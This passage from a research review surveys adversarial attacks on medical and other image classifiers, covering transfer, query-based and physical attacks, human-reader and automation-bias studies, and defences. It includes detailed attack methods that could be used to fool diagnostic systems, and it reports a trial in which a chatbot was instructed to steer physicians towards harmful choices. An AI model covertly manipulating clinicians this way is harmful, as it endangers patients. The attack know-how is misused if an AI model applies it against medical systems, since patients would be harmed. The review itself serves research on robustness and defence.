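The division puts all the gradients on the same scale, and $\mu$ sets how much of the running total to keep at each step. Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel over four steps are 3, 2, −1 and 2. The plain attack raises the pixel twice, lowers it once and raises it again. With $\mu$ = 1, the running totals are 3, 5, 4 and 6, so the attack raises the pixel every time, despite a reversal that may be specific to the surrogate. Momentum raised the success rate on Inception v4 to 48.8% without lowering it on the surrogate.

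Input variation aims to improve transfer by randomly changing the image during the attack. With probability $p$ at each step, the attack in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) shrinks the image to a random size, pads it with zeros and computes the gradient through both operations. Resizing disrupts perturbations that depend on exact pixel alignment, so the search favours those that don't. With $p$ = 1, the attack transferred much better but did worse on the surrogate, which never received the image in its original form during the search. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that input variation can reduce transfer when the surrogate is a robust model, and that resizing causes most of the reduction.

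Attacking several surrogates at once rests on a similar idea, since a direction that fools many networks is less likely to be a quirk of any one. Dong and colleagues averaged the networks' logits and computed one gradient for the average, which worked better than averaging the probabilities or losses.

### Estimating the gradient from answers

If the classifier returns a score for every class, the attacker can measure the gradient without a surrogate, by nudging one input value up and down by a small amount $h$:

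$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x+h\,e_i) - f(x-h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 at position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. Suppose $f$ is the gap between "normal" and "pneumonia" in the chest X-ray example. If $f$ is 1.996 when one pixel is brightened by $h = 0.01$ and 2.004 when it is darkened by the same amount, the slope is −0.4, so the attacker brightens that pixel.

Estimating the slope for each input value takes two queries. A 28 by 28 greyscale image has 784 values, so one full gradient takes 1,568 queries and a 20-step attack takes 31,360. *ZOO* (2017), which introduced an attack of this kind, reduces the number of queries by estimating the slope for randomly chosen values and updating them without estimating the full gradient. According to the review *Adversarial Examples* (2017), ZOO performed about as well as the Carlini and Wagner attack but required a lot of computation.

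ZOO uses differences between log-probabilities, which equal differences between logits: $\ln p_i - \ln p_t = z_i - z_t$. For the X-ray, ln 0.844 − ln 0.114 is 2.0, the gap between the original scores of 3 and 1. Anyone who can read precise probabilities can therefore use Carlini and Wagner's margin loss. A service that rounds to two decimals, however, would return 0.84 and 0.11 for both nudged X-rays, and the estimated slope would be zero.

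Some attacks need only the winning label. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) improves on an earlier method, Boundary Attack, which wasted queries on random moves that it then had to reject. Together, *Back in Black* (2021) and *PopSkipJump* (2021) describe the procedure as follows:

1. Add random noise to the image until the label changes.
2. Search along the line between this noisy image and the original for the point where the label flips. Each query halves the remaining distance, so ten queries reduce it to about a thousandth.
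3. Try small random moves from that point and use the resulting labels to estimate which direction leads away from the correct class.
4. Move in that direction, then return to step 2, which brings the image closer to the original.

The estimate in step 3 is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + r\,u_i)\,u_i,$$

where the $u_i$ are random directions, $r$ is a small distance, and $\phi$ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. Take an image with two pixels. Brightening the first gives a wrong label and darkening it gives the right one, while the label is wrong whichever way the second pixel moves. The two results for the second pixel cancel out, and the estimate points towards brightening the first.

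Both kinds of attack need a system that answers many queries about nearly identical images. An online service may allow that, but a hospital classifier that processes one scan per patient gives an outsider few chances to query it, and thousands of near-copies of one X-ray would stand out in its logs.

### One pattern for every image

An attacker who uses a universal perturbation does all the computation before the attack. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, computed universal perturbations for three tasks: classifying skin lesions into seven types, classifying retinal scans made by optical coherence tomography (OCT) into four classes, and detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. Their search goes through the training images in random order. For each one, it adds the current perturbation to the image,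 takes an FGSM step, adds that step to the perturbation, and shrinks the result to fit the size limit.

The table shows how often the finished pattern changed the label that Inception v3 gave to new images. The researchers set the limits as a percentage of the images' own average maximum brightness, converted here to brightness levels:

| | Skin lesions | OCT scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
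| Largest change, in brightness levels | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Labels changed by the pattern | 90.0% | 73.9% | 79.8% |
| Labels changed by a random pattern | 11.8% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The OCT figure is close to the maximum for a pattern that pushes every scan into one class. The test set had equal numbers of all four classes, so such a pattern can change only about 75% of the labels. A version limited by $L_2$ pushed almost every scan into one class, making the network diagnose abnormal blood vessel growth in 94% of healthy retinas. On the X-rays, the $L_2$ version mostly swapped the two diagnoses.

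The attacker could also choose the diagnosis. With half the $L_2$ limit of the untargeted attack on skin images, one pattern made the network label 94.4% of those images as melanoma, compared with 12.2% for a random pattern.

Hirano and colleagues needed the target model's gradients to compute their patterns, which work on any image but transferred poorly to other architectures. Untargeted patterns made on Inception v3 changed the labels of about 45% of skin lesion images, 10% of X-rays and 2% of OCT scans when tested on other architectures. Targeted patterns had essentially no effect on them. The noise pattern for pathology foundation models carried over to six other models, but it was allowed to change pixels by up to 20 brightness levels.

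### Transfer between medical models

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, tested what makes a surrogate good enough. They trained two architectures, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, to detect retinopathy in retinal photographs, 14 findings on chest X-rays, and breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. Some networks started from ImageNet weights and others from random ones. The researchers also split each training collection into two halves with no patients in common, so that the surrogate could learn from different patients than the target. The budget was about 2.5 brightness levels, and the AUROCs are averages over FGSM and PGD:

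| Target and surrogate | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pretrained on ImageNet** | | | |
| No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Different architecture | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| **Neither pretrained** | | | |
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, different patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
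| Different architecture | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different architecture, different patients | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Pretraining made attacks transfer much better on the retinal photographs and X-rays, even between architectures. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks keep some of what they learned from ImageNet, which brings their decision boundaries closer together. The lymph node results fit this explanation. Pretraining did not improve accuracy on that task, so the networks may have kept little of what they learned from ImageNet, and attacks transferred better without pretraining. When the targets were trained on a tenth of the usual data, however, pretraining increased transfer on all three tasks.

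A mismatch in pretraining also protected the target. When only the target was pretrained, its AUROC on retinal photographs fell only from 0.94 to 0.80, even though both models had the same architecture and training data. Giving the surrogate half as much data, from different patients, also weakened the attack. With the same architecture and no pretraining, the target's AUROC on retinal photographs was still 0.75 under attack.

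These results suggest that earlier medical tests favored the attacker. Finlayson and colleagues' surrogates had the same architecture and pretraining as their targets, and according to Bortsova and colleagues, every earlier medical study of transfer had trained the surrogate and target on the same data. An outsider attacking a product trained on private scans would probably do worse. But a developer who adapts a popular pretrained network using public images gives an attacker nearly everything needed to build a close copy.

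*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher transfer on four collections of medical images: 91% to 93% between vision transformers and 72% to 82% between convolutional networks. These figures are probably weak evidence about attacks, because the networks had their ImageNet weights and no training on medical images, and so would have misclassified many images without an attack. Increasing the budget from 2 to 32 brightness levels raised the success rate between convolutional networks only from 75.5% to 79.0%, whereas in Bortsova and colleagues' tests on retinal photographs, a sixfold increase lowered the AUROC under PGD from 0.72 to 0.34. Curl and colleagues also report 92.3% transfer for an attack on a group of surrogates, but the group appears to have included the target. They did not test transfer between convolutional networks and transformers.

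Other researchers are designing transfer attacks specifically for medical images. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) finds the lesion, changes only the pixels inside it, and disrupts the features that contribute most to the surrogate's diagnosis. Other networks presumably need to use the lesion too, which could help the attack transfer. Restricting the changes to the lesion also makes a check by doctors more important, because the perturbation covers the part of the image on which the diagnosis depends.

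### Printed photographs, stickers and road markings

An attacker who can't alter the file may still be able to alter what the camera sees. Kurakin and colleagues computed perturbations with full access to Inception v3, printed the altered pictures on an office printer, and photographed the pages with a phone under ordinary indoor light. The table shows the network's accuracy for a budget of 16 brightness levels, with 102 randomly chosen images per attack:

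| Attack | Unaltered, photographed | Altered, as a file | Altered, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Many small steps, any wrong class | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Many small steps, least likely class | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

The ranking of the attacks reversed. Small steps produce finer patterns, which printing and photography remove, while the cruder FGSM pattern survived almost intact. In a second test, Kurakin and colleagues used only pictures whose altered files the network misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.8. Compared with random pictures, this selection made FGSM more effective, lowering the network's accuracy on photographs from 36.4% to 5.1%. But it made the middle attack in the table less effective, raising accuracy from 49.0% to 60.0%, apparently because the high confidence in the file had come from delicate patterns that the photographs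 lost.

They had made no attempt to prepare the perturbations for the camera. An attacker can do so by averaging the loss over random changes $T$ in angle, distance, lighting and blur:

$$\max_\delta\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[L(T(x+\delta),\, y)\big]$$

Attacks on speech recognisers use simulated rooms in the same way. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues applied the method to a 3D-printed turtle, which Inception v3 labelled "rifle" in 82% of 100 photographs from different viewpoints. Brown, Mané and colleagues used it in *Adversarial Patch* (2017) to make a printed sticker that could cause a classifier to label a banana "toaster". In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and their own sign classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen in 84.8%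 of video frames taken from a moving car. All three attacks used gradients from models the researchers could inspect.

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (Tencent Keen Security Lab, 2019) reports the best-known test on a commercial car. The lab placed three small stickers on the road under controlled conditions. The car's software detected them as a lane marking and steered towards the oncoming lane. The researchers had already broken into the car's computer, and seem to have found effective markings by trying them and watching the software's output, without computing gradients. Tesla replied that a driver can take over at any time.

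### What an imaging pipeline does to a perturbation

A medical image also changes before it reaches the network, even if nobody prints it. Suppose software reduces an X-ray from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 256 by 256 by averaging blocks of 16 pixels. If an attacker moves each pixel up or down by 4 levels without regard to the blocks, the averaging mostly cancels the changes, leaving about 1 level. An attacker who knows about the resizing can move all 16 pixels in a block the same way, which changes the resized pixel by the full 4 levels. The attacker can backpropagate through the resizing because each resized pixel is a weighted sum of the original pixels.

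JPEG compression can erase an adversarial change to an image or enlarge it. It describes each small block of the image as a mixture of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. If the rounding goes in steps of 10, a change from 11 to 14 disappears because both become 10, but a change from 14 to 17 grows to a change from 10 to 20. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would make the gradient zero too, so the attacker has to replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

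Kurakin and colleagues measured how often such processing restores the right label. Changes in brightness and contrast restored it for fewer than 5% of the FGSM examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression restored it for as many as 80% to 90% of the examples made with many small steps, but no process restored it for all of them.

Intensity windowing matters mainly for CT scans, which record density in Hounsfield units (HU) over a range of thousands. Before classification, software often selects a narrower range and stretches it to fill the brightness scale:

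$$v = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\text{HU} - \text{lower limit}}{\text{width}},\; 0,\; 1\right)$$

A perturbation of 5 Hounsfield units (HU) in a CT scan becomes about 16 brightness levels out of 255 in a brain window 80 HU wide, but less than 1 level in a lung window 1,500 HU wide. The perturbation disappears where the scan's values fall outside the window. Bone at 700 HU, for example, is pure white in the brain window with or without the change, and the gradient there is zero. An attacker who alters the stored scan therefore needs to know which window the classifier uses, but this isn't necessary if the attacker can alter the image after windowing.

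If the attacker does not know the settings, or the software varies them at random, the attacker can again average the loss over plausible ones. *Defense-guided Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2020) points out that random resizing and padding, which can disrupt a perturbation when a defender uses them, also strengthen an attack that includes them in its search.

### How far success falls

The fairest picture of the cost of losing access comes from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They ran more than 100 transfer attacks, using 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and a budget of 16 brightness levels. The surrogate was ResNet-50, except in the row with four surrogates, and ViT and Swin are vision transformers:

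| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Many small steps | 99.6% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| With momentum and random resizing | 98.7% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| With momentum and four surrogates | 99.4% | (surrogate) | 32.2% | 65.3% |
| OPS, the best attack tested | 99.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

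The basic iterative attack loses most of its effectiveness when the target model differs from the surrogate. OPS, which averages gradients over many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the image, recovers nearly all of it, so poor transfer is partly a weakness of the older methods. Making the target predict a specific wrong class is harder. The targeted version of the attack, using four convolutional surrogates, succeeded on fewer than 1% of images against every transformer. The best targeted attack using ResNet-50 alone reached 41.5% on ViT and 84.3% on Swin.

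Transfer attacks also work on commercial models. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attacked a group of public CLIP models, cropping the image at random at each step. More than 90% of the time, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1 described the altered images as if they were a picture the attacker had chosen, as judged by an automatic comparison of the descriptions. These models write free text, so this rate cannot be compared with those in the table, where the network picks one of a thousand classes.

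Several other common comparisons are unfair. Tables of results for group attacks often include the surrogates themselves, so a high average can come largely from white-box results. Success rates may also count errors that the target makes without any attack. In Wang and colleagues' tests, nearly all the weaker attacks had success rates of about 40% against one adversarially trained network, which suggests that the network misclassified about that share of the images to begin with.

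New attacks can look better than they are because their inventors compare them with weak or unrelated ones. Under equal conditions, several later momentum methods did worse than one from 2021. The strongest attacks also compute many more gradients per image, and papers seldom report how many. Some researchers test the altered image without first saving it as an ordinary file, which a real attacker would usually have to do. These transfer tests also let each pixel change by up to 16 levels, twice the limit common in white-box tests on photographs and more than six times the limit Bortsova and colleagues used on medical images.

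## Studies with clinicians and other human observers

A change of 16 brightness levels may be visible, but visibility protects a patient only if someone looks at the image and acts on what they see. A radiologist could stop an attack by noticing the alteration, or by reading the image independently and overruling the classifier's wrong answer. Researchers have mostly tested these two abilities separately.

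### Spotting an altered mammogram

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, asked five breast-imaging specialists to pick out altered mammograms. They trained a convolutional network to recognise breast cancer on 4,346 images from 1,284 women. They then made the altered images with generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. One generator added cancerous-looking tissue to healthy mammograms, and another removed it from mammograms that showed cancer.

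These changes are much larger than the faint perturbations of a PGD attack. Zhou and colleagues reason that a radiologist can easily catch an attack that leaves the visible anatomy alone, because the classifier's output won't match the image. Removing the tumour from the image removes that mismatch, but it also means that many of these images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. If the tumour is gone, a radiologist may see no cancer either, and a classifier that outputs "no cancer" has described the image correctly, even though the patient still has cancer.

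The classifier correctly classified 363 of the 438 original test images, and the alterations changed its answer for 251 of those (69.1%). Removing cancer changed the answer for 42 of 44 images, and adding it did so for 209 of 319. The classifier's AUROC was only 0.82, and it missed 30 of the 74 cancers in the original images.

The radiologists looked at 436 mammograms, half of them altered, and marked each as real, not real or unsure. They then studied 100 training examples, each showing an original, its altered version and the difference between them, and judged 440 new images. They did not make diagnoses, and the images had a lower resolution than the originals.

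| Radiologist's experience | Altered images spotted, before → after training | Real images recognised, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Less than 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

Experience did not predict who would do well. The last column gives reason to doubt Zhou and colleagues' fairly hopeful view of training. After training, the radiologist with 13 years' experience spotted more altered images but also rejected half of the real ones, so she had probably become more suspicious rather than more perceptive. Only one of the five was more accurate overall after training (75%, up from 67%).

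Zhou and colleagues consider some false alarms acceptable, but whether they are depends on how common attacks are. Half the images in this experiment were altered. If an attacker instead altered one mammogram in 10,000, the best of the five radiologists, who rejected 6% of the real images before training, would raise about 600 false alarms and have a 71% chance of catching the altered one. Her false alarm rate may be higher than 6%, because she rejected 40 of 100 real images in an earlier session, when the radiologists did not know the images' origin.

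### When the clinician's reading changes

Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, asked about the diagnosis instead. Their attack uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator that can rebuild a picture under the guidance of a text prompt. The prompt $p$ describes a chest X-ray and includes a made-up word. A text encoder $E$ turns the prompt into numbers, and the generator $G$ uses them to rebuild the original X-ray $x$:

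$$\tilde{x} = G\big(x,\, E(p)\big)$$

The classifier scores the rebuilt image $\tilde{x}$, and the gradient of its loss runs back through the generator to the text encoder, the only part the attack adjusts. The attack sets no limit on how much each pixel can change. The generator is supposed to keep the result looking like an X-ray, and a separate loss term penalises visible differences.

The attack lowered the AUROC of a classifier for atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, from 0.79 to 0.39. Pal and colleagues report that it did more damage than PGD, but their PGD attack seems to have been weak. It left another classifier with an AUROC of 0.75, whereas PGD had reduced the AUROC of other chest X-ray classifiers to zero.

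An attack can change a classifier's answer trivially by changing the signs of disease in the image. To check for this, Pal and colleagues had a clinician, apparently just one, assess the altered images. The clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the images in the atelectasis task, but for only 73.8% in a task where the classifier looked for 15 findings at once. The paper does not report how many images these percentages are based on.

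The other 26.2% of the multi-disease images do not count as adversarial examples, because the clinician no longer gave the original answer. The attack may have added or removed signs of disease, so a classifier that changes its answer may be right about the altered image. If the attack changed the classifier's answer on 1,000 such images, only about 738 should count as successes.

The attack may also not have caused all of these changes. Clinicians do not always read the same X-ray the same way twice. If a clinician repeated each of the 15 findings 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole reading would stay the same only 74% of the time ($0.98^{15}$), even with two identical images. Having the clinician read some unaltered X-rays twice would have shown how much of the 26.2% was ordinary inconsistency.

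*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) describes an early test of whether people still recognise altered images. In the test, 349 people recruited online looked at original and altered handwritten digits, and they could still recognise the great majority of the altered ones.

Where the reading stayed the same, a clinician who looked at the X-ray without the classifier's help would have reached the original diagnosis. This is more reassuring for a hospital where a person reads every image than for one where software decides which images a person reads first.

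### Whether perturbations sway people

People can name an altered picture correctly and still respond slightly to the perturbation. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested for this effect in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked. One perturbation pushed neural networks towards a class such as "cat", and the other towards a class such as "truck". Participants had to choose the version that looked more like a cat. The true class was no help, because the photograph showed something else, such as an omelette. In other rounds they chose the version that looked more like a truck, so a general preference for the sharper or noisier version could not explain the results.

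With perturbations of two brightness levels, people chose the networks' favoured version 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was statistically reliable and grew with the size of the perturbation. But people made few mistakes when classifying a single altered image, even at 16 levels.

The effect is larger when people have less time. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed pictures briefly, with perturbations of 32 levels, people made more errors than with the same perturbations turned upside down. Turning a perturbation upside down makes a good control because it stays just as strong but no longer lines up with the picture. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) had reported a similar result. With unlimited time and perturbations of the same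 size, a smaller difference remained for cats and dogs (13.5% errors against 8.9%), though Veerabadran and colleagues concede that perturbations this strong may simply hide parts of the animal.

An older dispute is about whether people can predict how a network will classify an adversarial image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that they can, even when the image looks like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes most of this success to educated guessing, because participants had only a few labels to choose from and could match them to superficial features such as colour. Controlling for those factors reduced their agreement with the networks almost to chance.

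### Robust classifiers and human judgement

If people barely respond to perturbations, a classifier trained to resist them might be expected to judge images more as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers. They took two classifiers at a time and searched for an image $x$ that one would confidently assign to class $A$ and the other to class $B$, by minimising

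$$-\log f_1(A \mid x) - \log f_2(B \mid x).$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the probabilities from the two classifiers. The search used no gradients and worked through an image generator, so the results contained object-like shapes rather than static. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 images, with ten people judging each one.

Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images made to expose its own disagreements. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not too ambiguous for people to agree on.

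The four classifiers' scores had to average about 50%, or chance level, because the two being compared always disagreed and anyone who sided with one contradicted the other. The result is still informative because no classifier stood out. Reznik and colleagues calculated that a classifier with human-like judgement would have scored above 85%, which would have pushed the others below 50%. Even on images that all ten people classified the same way, the four scores stayed between 45.3% and 54.5%.

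Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, give a fairer idea of the general gap between classifiers and people. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 did not agree with participants noticeably more often.

These results are consistent with the classifiers being robust, because their training covered only changes of up to 4/255 around real photographs, and the generated images were not confined to that range. Outside it, a robust classifier can still be confident in an answer that nearly everyone would reject.

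### Overruling a wrong answer

Doctors find it harder to reject a suggested answer when they see it before making up their own minds. The evidence on this deference comes from experiments in which researchers supplied wrong advice without using adversarial images. Zhou and colleagues left the effect of altered images on radiologists' diagnoses to future work.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence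 Tools in Imaging Reporting* makes clear that the higher figures are for correct advice. Radiologists may have copied some of those correct ratings, so the drop probably overstates the harm compared with having no advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* also reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

Experience gave more protection in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI's marks and in 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks. The study had only nine readers, so it is weak evidence that experts are unaffected by wrong AI marks, especially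 given the mammography result.

Misleading AI output can change how clinicians manage a patient even when their diagnosis is correct. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents saw misleading risk estimates for breast images. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. A study that recorded only diagnoses would have missed these errors. Residents chose the right management despite a wrong category in only 4.3% of evaluations.

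Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors would learn from results that contradicted the AI. They recruited people online who said they were physicians, 105 for one experiment and 118 for another. Each participant decided whether to treat 60 fictitious patients, half of whom an AI had supposedly classified as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the participant learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, since the drug worked equally well for both groups:

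| | Drug that worked | Drug that did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Drug's rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Drug's rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating, on a scale from 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 |

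The physicians' treatment choices hid some of the evidence that the drug was useless. Someone who treats 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients leaves only about 3 of 30 untreated, too few to show how many would have recovered without the drug. This explanation is weaker for the "less sensitive" patients in the second experiment. A typical participant treated 11 of them, left 19 untreated, and saw similar recovery rates in both cases, but still rated the drug at 47. The wrong labels can explain the gap of about 20 points between the "highly sensitive" and "less sensitive" patients, but not why participants believed the drug worked at all. People often believe a treatment works when most patients recover with or without it.

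In the first experiment, neither trust in AI nor a positive attitude towards it measurably affected treatment decisions. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable, because the disease was invented and participants had little other information. A radiologist, by contrast, can examine the image. The experiments also had no comparison group given labels from another source, and an earlier study with the general public had found the same pattern without mentioning AI, so the label may matter more than its source.

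The timing of the AI's suggestion may also matter. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own view. Participants in the study by Vinas and colleagues always saw the label first.

A chatbot can also argue for a wrong answer. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, had 225 physicians work through neurological intensive care cases with a chatbot. The physicians did not know that the researchers had instructed it to steer them towards correct options in some cases and harmful ones in others. Harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49%, and correct ones fell from 83% to 25%. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the misleading chatbot, 141 reported nothing unusual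 about it. Only two physicians in the trial suspected systematic manipulation.

The 49% does not estimate the effect of an adversarial X-ray, because a misleading chatbot rather than an altered input caused the result. Unlike the chatbot, a classifier that outputs "pneumonia, 0.57" cannot answer a doctor's objections. The trial does show that doctors can accept bad advice in their own field even when they have specialist knowledge and the authority to decide.

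### The legal risk of disagreeing

Doctors may also have a legal reason to defer to AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on experiments with mock jurors who judged radiologists accused of missing a disease. When an AI had flagged the disease and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% sided with the patient in a case about a brain bleed and 78.7% in a case about lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that in the brain bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed. Telling jurors how often the AI made mistakes helped the radiologist.

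The AI was right in these cases, so they do not show how a jury would treat a doctor who correctly overruled a classifier. Such a doctor would seldom end up in court, because the patient would not have been harmed. But a radiologist cannot be sure that a false alarm is false. Dismissing it carries a legal risk, whereas another scan mostly costs money and worries the patient. An attack that adds a false finding could exploit this pressure to order another scan. An attack that hides a disease creates no such pressure, since jurors were, if anything, slightly more lenient when the AI had also missed the bleed.

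In November 2026, according to Bettelheim, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Reading scans twice might also help protect them. In a follow-up study that Penn State announced in March 2026, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a bleed. Some were told that the radiologist had read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and others that the radiologist had read it twice. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% blamed the radiologist after a single reading and 53% after two. A second reading takes time, though, and saving time is one of the main reasons for using AI in radiology.

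## Tests of defences

Clinicians can miss an altered image or defer to a wrong answer, so developers also try to make the classifier resist perturbations. A new defence often looks strong against the attacks its inventors tried. An adaptive attack is a much harder test because the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to get around it.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

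$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's search, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever that search finds. In practice, the software alternates between the two:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Attack each image with PGD, using the network's current weights.
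3. Compute the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.
4. Move the weights a small step downhill on that loss.
5. Repeat with the next batch, running PGD afresh because the weights have changed.

Each PGD step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the weight update takes one more of each. Adversarial training with $K$ attack steps therefore takes about $K+1$ times as long as normal training. A network that normally trains in a day needs about eight days with 7 steps and three weeks with 20. A single FGSM step would cut this to two days, but a network trained against a weak attack may learn to resist only that attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that many combinations of adversarial training with another defence were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack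 used in training did not reliably find adversarial examples.

In the three-input linear model with weights 2, −3 and 1, an attacker with ε = 0.2 can always lower the score by 0.2 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 1.2, and larger weights would allow a larger drop. Suppose the third input averages 0.55 in class A and 0.45 in class B. That difference helps the model classify unaltered inputs, but an attacker who can move the input by 0.2 can reverse it. Adversarial training therefore pushes the third weight towards zero, and the classifier loses some real evidence. Networks lose non-robust features in much the same way, which helps explain why their clean accuracy falls.

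### Defences that hide the gradient

Some defences make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. If software rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classification, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, as with the rounding in JPEG compression, so PGD has no direction to follow. But changing a pixel from 0.52 to 0.56 still changes its rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, and the network may be as easy to fool as before.

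In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested all nine defences that had been accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and claimed to withstand white-box attacks without offering a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on hidden gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the seventh partially.

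For rounding and similar steps, they ran the real preprocessing step $g$ on the forward pass but treated it as if it did nothing on the backward pass:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The approximation works because such a step is meant to leave the image nearly unchanged, but it must be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used a smooth substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack on one defence failed completely.

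Other defences change the image at random, which makes any single gradient unreliable. The attack on these defences averaged the gradient over many random draws. Some defences run a long optimisation on the image before classifying it, and gradients through so many steps explode or vanish. The attack on these used a change of variables to avoid differentiating through the optimisation.

These attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for the six defences they defeated completely, and to 55% for the one they defeated partially. The two defences that did not hide gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255, and the other kept 15% with half that budget.

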